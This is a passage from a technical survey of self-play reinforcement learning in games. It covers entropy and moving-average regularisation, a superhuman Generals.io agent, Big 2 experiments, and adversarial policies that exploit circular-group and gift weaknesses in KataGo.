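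Exploitability depends heavily on the strength of the regularisation. The three general methods had their lowest average exploitability with an entropy weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who ran PPO with a library's default settings may therefore have tested it with too little regularisation.

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, with hidden moves on a 3×3 board and no element of chance. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Training stopped at 10 million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. The early stop may have hurt NFSP in particular, because at its default setting 10 million steps add only about a million records to the memory used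 to train its average policy.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these points in seven games, including the two abrupt board games and no-limit Texas hold'em, with five seeds each. It gave NFSP and PSRO a PPO learner for finding best responses, instead of the deep Q-networks that Rudolph and colleagues had used, and trained for up to 250,000 updates. Both methods still often learned more slowly than the regularised ones, and in some games they ended up worse.

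Yu and colleagues also tested a version of R-NaD that kept its altered rewards and changing reference but replaced its update rule with PPO. This sometimes worsened results in the smallest games, but in the larger ones it closed most of the gap to their own method, which also combines PPO with a reference that changes in stages. This suggests that R-NaD's weak results in large games were due more to its update rule than to its regularisation.

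PPO's advantage also depends on having a fast simulator. *NashDreamer* is designed for problems like cyber defence, where real interactions take a lot of time or resources. It learns a model of the game and trains mostly on play simulated by that model. This reduced the number of real games needed early in training, but the method still relies on a regularised update to train the policy that chooses its moves.

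### EMAgnet: a reference that follows the policy

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards every action equally, including actions that are always bad. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace the uniform reference with a moving average of the policy network's own weights. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\bar\theta$ for the average, training minimises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\bar\theta+\tau\theta,$$

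where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull and $\tau$ controls how quickly the average follows the policy. The penalty is large when the policy abandons an action that the average still uses. If the average plays scissors 30% of the time and the policy has cut it to 1%, scissors alone adds 0.3 × ln 30, or about 1, to the divergence. An action that both have almost stopped using adds almost nothing. The reference can thus forget bad actions while preserving those that recently worked.

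Matching pennies shows why the speed of the average matters. Let $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ be the players' moving averages:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=4v-k(u-\bar u),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-4u-k(v-\bar v),\qquad \frac{d\bar u}{dt}=\tau(u-\bar u),\qquad \frac{d\bar v}{dt}=\tau(v-\bar v).$$

The policies can settle only where each equals its own average. The pull is zero there, so they settle at the true equilibrium, and the trainer does not have to weaken the pull to remove an error. With $k=1$ and $\tau=1$, the distance from equilibrium falls tenfold in about 2.3 units of time, as quickly as with a fixed reference. This takes about 24 units with $\tau=0.1$, because the slow-moving averages hold back convergence, and about 21 with $\tau=10$, because the averages follow the policies so closely that the pull barely damps the circling.

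Maidment and colleagues tested EMAgnet on three small games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and three-card Kuhn poker. They then added bad actions in two ways. The forfeit versions let a player give up at any decision, which is worse than any ordinary loss. In the control versions, the player must also walk across a grid to a square that stands for the action it wants, and forfeits if it does not arrive in time. In rock-paper-scissors, the player has four steps to reach a square four steps away, with five possible moves at each step. At most 18 of the 625 possible sequences reach any of the three squares, so an untrained agent forfeits at least 97% of the time.

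The researchers compared against PPO with two schedules for weakening the entropy bonus, one linear and the other a power law, as in Ataraxos. For each method in each game, they searched 700 settings with three seeds each, then ran the best one with 24 seeds. The table shows the mean exploitability.

| Game | PPO, linear schedule | PPO, power-law schedule | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged weights |
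|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock, paper, scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock, paper, scissors with control | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
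| Goofspiel with control | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker with control | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The differences in plain rock, paper, scissors were not statistically significant. In the other eight games, at least one of EMAgnet's two policies was significantly less exploitable than both versions of PPO. For scale, *BluffJAX* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.458 for a player that moves at random in Kuhn poker. All the methods solve that game fairly well, and EMAgnet's advantage is small in absolute terms.

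The advantage is largest in the control versions of Goofspiel and rock, paper, scissors. While the entropy bonus is strong, PPO moves at random and forfeits. Once the bonus is weak enough for PPO to walk to a square, it is too weak to keep the policy mixing its actions, and in rock, paper, scissors the policy settles near a single action. EMAgnet's pull toward its reference policy stays equally strong throughout training, because the reference policy stops forfeiting on its own.

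The averaged weights often gave a less exploitable policy than the latest weights. Averaging is less risky here than with unrelated networks because the weights all come from one continuous run. It also takes no extra computation, since training already uses the average.

All nine games are strategically small, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "large games". Even the control versions reduce exactly to the forfeit versions, which made it possible to calculate exploitability.

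### FootsiesGym: strong in matches, easy to exploit

The results were different in *FootsiesGym*, a fighting game by McDonald and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on EMAgnet. They compared EMAgnet with two versions of PPO, one with a fixed entropy weight of 0.025 and one whose weight fell from 0.1 to zero. They also included the agents trained partly against a prioritised pool of checkpoints. Those agents had won head to head but were not significantly harder to exploit than PPO. Each training run lasted 25 million steps.

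EMAgnet beat both PPO versions, with 2,400 games per pairing. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new agents to beat each finished policy, those agents did best against EMAgnet. The pool-trained agents were significantly harder to exploit than EMAgnet. The difference between EMAgnet and PPO was not significant, so there is only weak evidence that EMAgnet is easier to exploit than PPO. Its wins over PPO clearly did not mean that it was harder to exploit.

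McDonald and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error, whereas the EMAgnet paper had used 2,100 tuning runs for each method in each game. McDonald and colleagues make no firm claim about which method is better. EMAgnet's starting learning rate was also ten times that of the other methods, so the reference policy was not the only difference.

Its moving average may also have been too slow. With $\tau=0.0001$, the average lags about 10,000 updates behind the policy, but 25 million steps provide only about 8,100 batches of games. If the average is updated once per batch, the untrained network's weights still make up 44% of it at the end of training. If it is updated after each of the eight passes through a batch, the lag is about 15% of the run. Nobody has tested whether a faster average would fix the problem.

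The adversaries may have missed weaknesses as well. The game's directional special attack requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while pressing a direction, which a random player does about 0.001% of the time. Almost none of the trained agents learned to use it. The adversaries learned with the same settings as the fixed-entropy PPO agents, so they probably did not discover it either. If a policy has no defence against this attack, its measured exploitability understates how exploitable it is.

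### References that lag too far behind

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies the effect of an out-of-date reference. Its method also pulls the policy towards a running average of its own weights, but trains against an average opponent instead of the current one. Savcı argues that if the policy moves a distance $D$ per update and the reference lags $\ell$ updates behind, the pull grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda\ell D$. A slow reference only slows training in matching pennies, but Savcı suggests that in a large game the pull can outweigh what the agent learns from its rewards and return it to an older, weaker policy.

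Savcı compared a running-average reference with a snapshot like R-NaD's, which stays fixed for $K$ updates and then jumps to the current policy. The running average has a constant lag of about $1/\tau$. The snapshot's lag grows from zero to $K-1$, so its longest lag is twice its average. The test used a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, in which two players compete for coins on a grid. A run counted as collapsed if a newly trained adversary could get a positive return against the final policy. Each percentage covers 40 runs, ten at each of four strengths of the pull toward the reference.

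| Longest lag, in updates | Collapsed with a running average | Collapsed with a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

Up to a lag of 400, the longest lag predicts the collapse rate almost equally well for both kinds of reference. A running average therefore has a practical advantage if the trainer chooses settings by average lag. At an average lag of about 100, training never collapsed with the running average but collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the snapshot. Replacing the snapshot twice as often removes this difference, and the two methods performed equally well at their best settings.

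The safe lag may be very different in other games. DeepNash became a strong Stratego player even though it kept each reference for at least 10,000 learning steps. According to Savcı's formula, the danger depends on both the number of updates and how far the policy moves in each one. Savcı also did not test gradual reference changes like DeepNash's.

### A game where regularisation made things worse

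Savcı also trained agents on four board games in which both players see everything. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary beat each finished policy, averaged over eight seeds, so lower numbers are better.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | Fixed reference | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
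| Hex, 11×11 | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Connect Four and Othello, the moving references helped a lot, while the fixed one barely helped. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also won 59% of its 2,048 games against GARIP and 67% of its 2,048 games against R-NaD. No method learned to play Hex robustly, even with ten times as much training.

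Savcı's explanation is that regularisation helps only where plain self-play cycles. In Animal Shogi, the adversary's win rate against the plain agent fell during training from 52% to 35% to 28%, as expected if the agent was converging. In Connect Four, it fell only from 90% to 82%. The results fit this explanation, but the small drop in Connect Four does not prove that the agent was cycling. An agent that stops exploring too early can also remain easy to beat, and in that case regularisation would help by keeping its play varied. Playing the saved checkpoints against one another would help distinguish these two causes.

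## Generals.io: training against the current self alone

In small games, well-tuned PPO without a pool of past opponents matched or beat the specialised methods. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this holds in a large real-time strategy game, the kind DeepMind built the AlphaStar league for. Their agent trained only against its current self and became the top-ranked player on the game's public ladder.

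### The game

Two players fight on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, about a fifth of which are impassable mountains. Each player starts with one cell, the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. On each turn, a player can move the army on one cell to a neighbouring cell. When two armies meet, they cancel out one for one, and the larger army's remaining units survive.

Generals and castles each produce one unit every second turn, and capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 units. Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell a player owns also gains a unit, so taking land early gives a player more units later.

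Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and units, but not where they are. Each player chooses a move every half second without seeing the other's choice.

These rules make cycling likely. A player who has just spent units on a castle is weak for a while and can lose to an early attack. A player who keeps enough units at home can repel that attack, but falls behind an opponent who spends units on castles. The best plan therefore depends on the opponent's, which the fog hides. Straka and colleagues did not measure how common such cycles are.

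### The training

One network with 15 million parameters plays both sides and learns from both players' moves. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, with no reward for intermediate progress. The network does not imitate human games. It trains using PPO with an entropy bonus whose weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.006. The starting weight is at the bottom of the range that worked best in a 7,000-run comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, and the final weight is no higher than many library defaults.

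The learning rate falls to about a fifth of its initial value. Straka and colleagues tried three combinations of learning-rate and entropy-weight schedules, with one run each, and all three produced agents of similar strength. They suspect the range of a schedule matters more than its shape.

An untrained agent on a full-sized map almost never finds the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Training therefore starts with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increases the distance in five stages, ending at 17 to 28 steps. The agent moves to the next stage when it wins at least 60% of 512 games against a player that moves at random.

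The agent also uses Ataraxos's filter, training only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. The table shows the results of varying this share, with five runs per setting.

| Share of moves kept | Iterations in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after about 4,400 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
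| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

The filter helps mainly by saving time. Many moves come from positions where the game is already decided, and skipping them cuts an iteration from about 20 seconds to 9. The agent uses the saved time to play new games with its improved policy. Unlike in Ataraxos, the filter had no clear benefit after equal numbers of iterations, and two of the five runs that kept 25% of moves were still far behind.

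### Two months on the public ladder

The full training run took seven days on four H200 GPUs and covered about 40 billion game turns. Straka and colleagues then ran the agent on the ladder from April to June 2026 without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

The agent played the two strongest humans, beating Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The second result is less certain, since an evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The researchers also recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. The agent came first at every setting, but at the setting that gives the most weight to recent games, there was a 25% chance that another player was rated at least as high.

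Mithraaaa, a top player, had far more opportunity to find a repeatable weakness in 256 games against the agent than Niemeijer had in his 20 against Ataraxos. But Mithraaaa's games were ordinary ladder games, with half a second per move and no prize for finding flaws. The researchers did not train an adversary against the agent, so its exploitability is unknown.

### Playing with averaged weights

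The agent on the ladder did not use the latest weights from training. It used a moving average, updated once per iteration:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow0.999\,\bar\theta+0.001\,\theta.$$

This average covers roughly the last 1,000 iterations. It has no effect on training, unlike the average in EMAgnet, which pulls on the policy.

Straka and colleagues tested the averaged weights in three large runs. Every 1,000 iterations, the averaged weights played 500 games against the latest weights from the same run. They lost at first because the untrained network still made up over a third of the average after 1,000 iterations. From iteration 4,000, they were ahead at every checkpoint of every run. Their mean lead was 65 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring 59%. By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or 55%.

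The researchers suggest two reasons. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and it may preserve ways of playing against opponents that the latest policy no longer meets.

The second explanation requires that averaging weights has a similar effect to averaging policies, which is not true of neural networks in general. It is approximately true if the weights change little over the period. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights after iteration $k$ and $w_k$ their share of the average, so that $\bar\theta=\sum_k w_k\theta_k$. For small changes, an action's probability is roughly linear in the weights:

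$$\pi_{\theta_k}(a|s)\approx\pi_{\bar\theta}(a|s)+\nabla_\theta\pi_{\bar\theta}(a|s)\cdot(\theta_k-\bar\theta).$$

Averaging over $k$ removes the last term, because the weighted differences from an average add up to zero. This leaves

$$\sum_k w_k\,\pi_{\theta_k}(a|s)\approx\pi_{\bar\theta}(a|s).$$

A single network can therefore approximate a mixture of recent policies. The error grows with the square of the differences between the policies' weights, so the method fails when those differences are large. It also averages the policies separately in each situation, whereas fictitious play averages over whole games. The two averages are close when the policies are similar, but small differences per move can add up in games of about 730 turns.

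Matching pennies shows how much such an average can help when the players are circling. If the average's memory, the time over which old values fade, is $m$ times as long as one full circle, the averaged policies follow a circle that is smaller by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi m)^2}}.$$

A memory as long as one circle shrinks the radius to 16% of its original size, but a memory a tenth as long shrinks it only to 85%. If the players spiral outwards, so do their averages. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) derives this shrinking for the same kind of game. The paper studies generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. An equal average over all of training would reach the centre of the circle, but in the paper's experiments, averaging over very long periods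 made results worse, probably because it included outdated networks.

The Generals.io average should therefore remove most of any cycle that takes up to about 1,000 iterations, but little of one that takes 10,000. Unlike an opponent pool, it never makes the learner practise against old strategies.

The experiment can't distinguish between the researchers' two explanations. The lead shrank as the learning rate fell, but smaller updates reduce both random noise and the differences between recent policies. Playing both versions against much older checkpoints, or training adversaries against both, would be more informative.

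Other results also favour averaging. In four of their nine games, Maidment and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from averaging EMAgnet's weights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Ataraxos played at least as well with averaged weights as with the latest ones, and varied less across three training runs.

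### What the earlier agent gained from a pool

A year earlier, a pool of past agents had seemed useful in the same game. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a network to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play. Plain self-play made it too aggressive, and experienced players could fend off its attacks. They added rewards for gaining land, units and castles, and then trained the agent against a pool of its three most recent predecessors. These opponents always chose their most likely move, because new agents otherwise learned to exploit their random mistakes.

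The version with the pool won 70.2% of 2,000 games against the version without it. However, each version won 73.6% of its games against the network that only imitated humans, so the pool's benefit depended on the opponent.

The 2026 agent won 22 of 23 games against this predecessor and lost the other because of a connection failure. But it had a different kind of network, a much faster simulator and 672 GPU-hours of training instead of 36. Straka and colleagues did not train a version of the new agent with a pool. Their result shows that a pool was unnecessary for superhuman play in this game, but it does not show that adding one would have made the agent worse.

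The researchers did test the extra rewards, and agents trained with them were about 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours but only about 90 ahead after 48. The full run used roughly ten times as much experience as this test, so the researchers expect the gap to narrow further. A pool might also matter less in a longer run, or it might matter more because the agent has more time to forget old skills.

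### Big 2 and the diluted learning signal

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares the two kinds of training directly. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which each player starts with 13 cards and tries to be the first to get rid of them. The study trained PPO agents against three kinds of opponent and tested them in 1,000 games against each of three hand-written players. An agent as good as its three opponents would win 25% of the time.

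| Training opponents | Wins against random player | Wins against greedy player | Wins against smart player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart player only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained against itself even beat the smart player more often than the agent that had trained only against that player. According to the study, this is because a fixed, predictable opponent leads to a narrow range of situations, and the checkpoint-trained agent scored lower because some of its opponents were too easy, which diluted the learning signal. If a learner beats an opponent 95% of the time, the variance of the results is less than a fifth of what it would be in an even match, so the results do little to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

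The experiment is only weak evidence for this argument. With 1,000 games per test, none of the differences between the first two rows is statistically significant on its own, and each row comes from one training run. Each agent trained on only 320,000 games, and the author cautions that a longer run might favour training against old opponents.

The agents also learned from different amounts of data, because only seats played by the current policy provide training examples. The current policy plays all four seats when it trains against itself alone, fewer when old checkpoints hold some of them, and one when it trains only against the smart player. Part of self-play's advantage may therefore come from having more examples per game.

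Playing against old checkpoints also reduces the number of training examples in two-player games, but only slightly if such games are rare. If 20% of games are against checkpoints, the learner gets examples from both sides in 80% of games and from one side in the rest, which is 10% fewer than if it always played itself. If all games are against checkpoints, it gets half as many.

In return, a pool makes the learner's problem change less often. Rho and colleagues note that the mix of opponents stays fixed until the next checkpoint joins the pool. McDonald and colleagues used a fighting game, which is closer to Generals.io than Big 2 is because it has two players and strongly cyclic tactics. Their pool-trained agents' head-to-head wins suggest that the benefits of a pool outweighed any dilution in that game.

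## Go: strong self-play programs with weaknesses an adversary can find

Researchers have trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which learns by playing itself, as the Generals.io agent does. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs. The Generals.io researchers did not train an adversary against their agent.

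In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, so self-play ought to be steadier in Go than in poker or Stratego.

### Why perfect information helps

Every Go position $s$ has a fixed value under perfect play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, define it as the final result if the game is over, and otherwise as

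$$v^*(s)=\max_a\big[-v^*(f(s,a))\big],$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign appears because the turn passes to the opponent. A player who always picks a move that reaches this maximum plays perfectly and never needs to randomise.

The formula also suggests how learning can settle. The best final move depends only on the rules, so it doesn't change when the opponent does. Once both players have learned the final moves, the best moves just before them also stop changing, and so on back to the opening. Matching pennies has no such starting point, because each player's best choice always depends on the other's.

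This argument only works if training visits every position often enough. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that Go's game tree has roughly $10^{360}$ positions, so no program can come close to visiting them all that often. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that imperfect Go players can beat each other in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Search as a teacher

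AlphaGo's policy network first imitated human moves and then learned from the results of its own games. A win made all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from a search instead, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest

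$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, $P$ is the probability that the network gives the move, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates $Q$ for every move on the path. The visit counts then give the probabilities $\pi$ from which the program chooses its move. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

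$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

which pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the search's, and its evaluation $v$ towards the final result $z$.

The search makes the learner less dependent on its opponent's current policy. Suppose a move wins only because the opponent misses a good reply. Learning from results alone would reinforce the move until the opponent learned that reply, but a search may find the reply immediately and lead the learner to choose other moves.

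The network still learns its evaluation from games between imperfect players. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) calls this a moving-target problem, because the network generates its own targets while it changes. The paper counts positions that a player would have lost under perfect play but went on to win. Each such game trains the network to rate a losing position as good.

The search can also miss good moves to which the network gives very low probabilities. If $c=1$ and the network gives a move a probability of 0.01%, the bonus for trying it is only 0.004 after 1,600 simulations, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The bonus reaches 0.32 only after 10 million simulations.

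### From an opponent pool to continuous updates

AlphaGo's policy network trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues say this practice prevented overfitting to the current policy. They added a version to the pool every 500 iterations. Training ran for 10,000 iterations of 128 games each and took one day, so the pool grew to about 20 versions.

Silver and colleagues then froze the self-play policy, so the opponent changed only during the one day of policy training. They trained a separate value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. To vary the positions, they let the imitation network play the opening of each game and inserted one random move before the self-play policy took over. The self-play policy beat the imitation network in over 80% of direct games, but the imitation network was better at suggesting moves for the finished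 program's search. They suspect this is because people consider a more diverse set of moves.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and had no pool of opponents. Its best network so far generated all the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, a new candidate played 400 games against that network and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them, so the opponent stayed fixed between replacements. An equally strong candidate would pass this test only about 2% of the time, so each new network was probably an improvement on the one it replaced. However, the test didn't measure how the new network would do against any other opponent.

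Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The evidence for smooth learning is a curve of Elo ratings, which would not reveal a weakness that all the rated programs share.

Silver, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) dropped the test in AlphaZero. They updated one network continuously and always used its latest version to generate games. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength within 24 hours in Go, chess and shogi, so the test was not essential for strong play.

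### The window of recent games

AlphaGo Zero did not train only on its newest games. It drew positions evenly from the latest 500,000 games, and since it played them in batches of 25,000, the window covered 20 batches from up to 20 different networks. If $n_k(s)$ is the number of times batch $k$ reached position $s$, and $v_k(s)$ is the average result from there, then the evaluation that best fits the window is

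$$v(s)=\frac{\sum_k n_k(s)\,v_k(s)}{\sum_k n_k(s)}.$$

This averages over recent opponents without playing any games against old ones. If every batch reaches $s$ equally often, replacing the oldest batch with a new one moves the target by at most 2/20, or 0.1. But when the program finds a defence that turns a winning position into a losing one, the old results take 20 batches to disappear completely.

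The window also limits the program's memory. It held about 10% of the games from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and under 2% of those from its 40-day run. If a lesson comes up once in a million games, the window contains no example of it about 60% of the time.

### Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learns the same way as AlphaZero, with several changes that make training more efficient. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. Because the frozen copy did not learn, the adversary faced an ordinary one-player problem.

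The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The adversary could query that network but not see its weights. Because an untrained player would lose every game, it trained first against early KataGo checkpoints, then against later ones, and finally against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

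The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

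Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary exploited a different weakness, which KataGo also had without the patch.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

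KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The result at that setting implies an exploitability of about 0.95 or more, where 1 is the worst possible. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle is surprising if play in Go becomes less cyclic as skill increases, as in the spinning-top theory. In that theory's layered model, KataGo cannot be in a higher layer than the adversary, because the adversary usually beats it.

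### Misjudging circular groups

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, usually around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

People can also learn to use this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, and people have used the same approach to beat several more.

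### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it with 0.08% of self-play games starting from positions in which such an attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of games against the original adversary even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training against the retrained networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

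In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer KataGo networks and tried two others. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The adversary's role resembles that of the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

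| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra starting positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra starting positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used circular groups. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time won only 27% of games when that network searched 65,536 positions. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training this adversary took less than 5% as much compute as training the program.

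The nine rounds show little sign of cycling or forgetting. When KataGo searched at least 16 positions, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's continued success against earlier adversaries to its training window, which was long enough to include games from every round. But each new adversary found another variant of the attack. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds.

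### The position in 2026

In August 2026, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he also believes he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick when they played in 2017, a match he lost. That is plausible because many similar programs share the weakness, but it is a player's account and not a controlled test.

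A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. However, he had a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Pelrine, by contrast, gave away nine stones and still won by attacking a known weakness.

### Why the weakness persists

One explanation is that self-play hardly ever visits the relevant positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, which summarizes the repair attempts, Wu writes that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but circular groups are too rare for the network to learn them. The extra starting positions quickly worked against the original adversary, which supports this explanation.

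But in the nine-round experiment, KataGo played many games against circular attacks and still lost to new variants, so rarity alone does not explain its losses. The network seems to represent these groups poorly, so that what it learns about one ring does not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variants much alike and about equally easy to handle. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network react differently when changing a single stone breaks the ring, and that training on circular positions alters the same channels.

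Wu had earlier suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. The transformer also failed, which is evidence that convolution is not the main cause, though another design might still do better.

Rarity and poor representation can reinforce each other. Wu lists many ways rings differ, including their size, the empty points inside them and the strength of the stones they surround. If the network needs examples of each combination, thousands of games against one adversary may teach it little about the next one.

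The shape that exposes a weakness need not be rare. Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move. Wu notes that similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, where the rule almost never matters. His best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule and overgeneralised.

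Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play settled into a local equilibrium, in which training gives neither copy of the network a reason to change. KataGo is certainly not at a true equilibrium, or no opponent could beat it so often. Both copies wrongly evaluate the ring as safe, so one doesn't protect it and the other doesn't attack it. Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one game in 10,000, and the opponent attacks it correctly in one of every 10,000 such games. Then only one game in 100 million would reveal the danger, and AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had 29 million games.

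Poor representation could also affect a network trained on a fixed set of games. In the other two explanations, the problem is that the opponent is too similar to the learner, not that it changes too fast. There is one hint that weaknesses also shift during training. The adversary that beat the final KataGo network did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly against a much earlier, weaker one. This may be forgetting, or the adversary may only have adapted to how the later networks respond.

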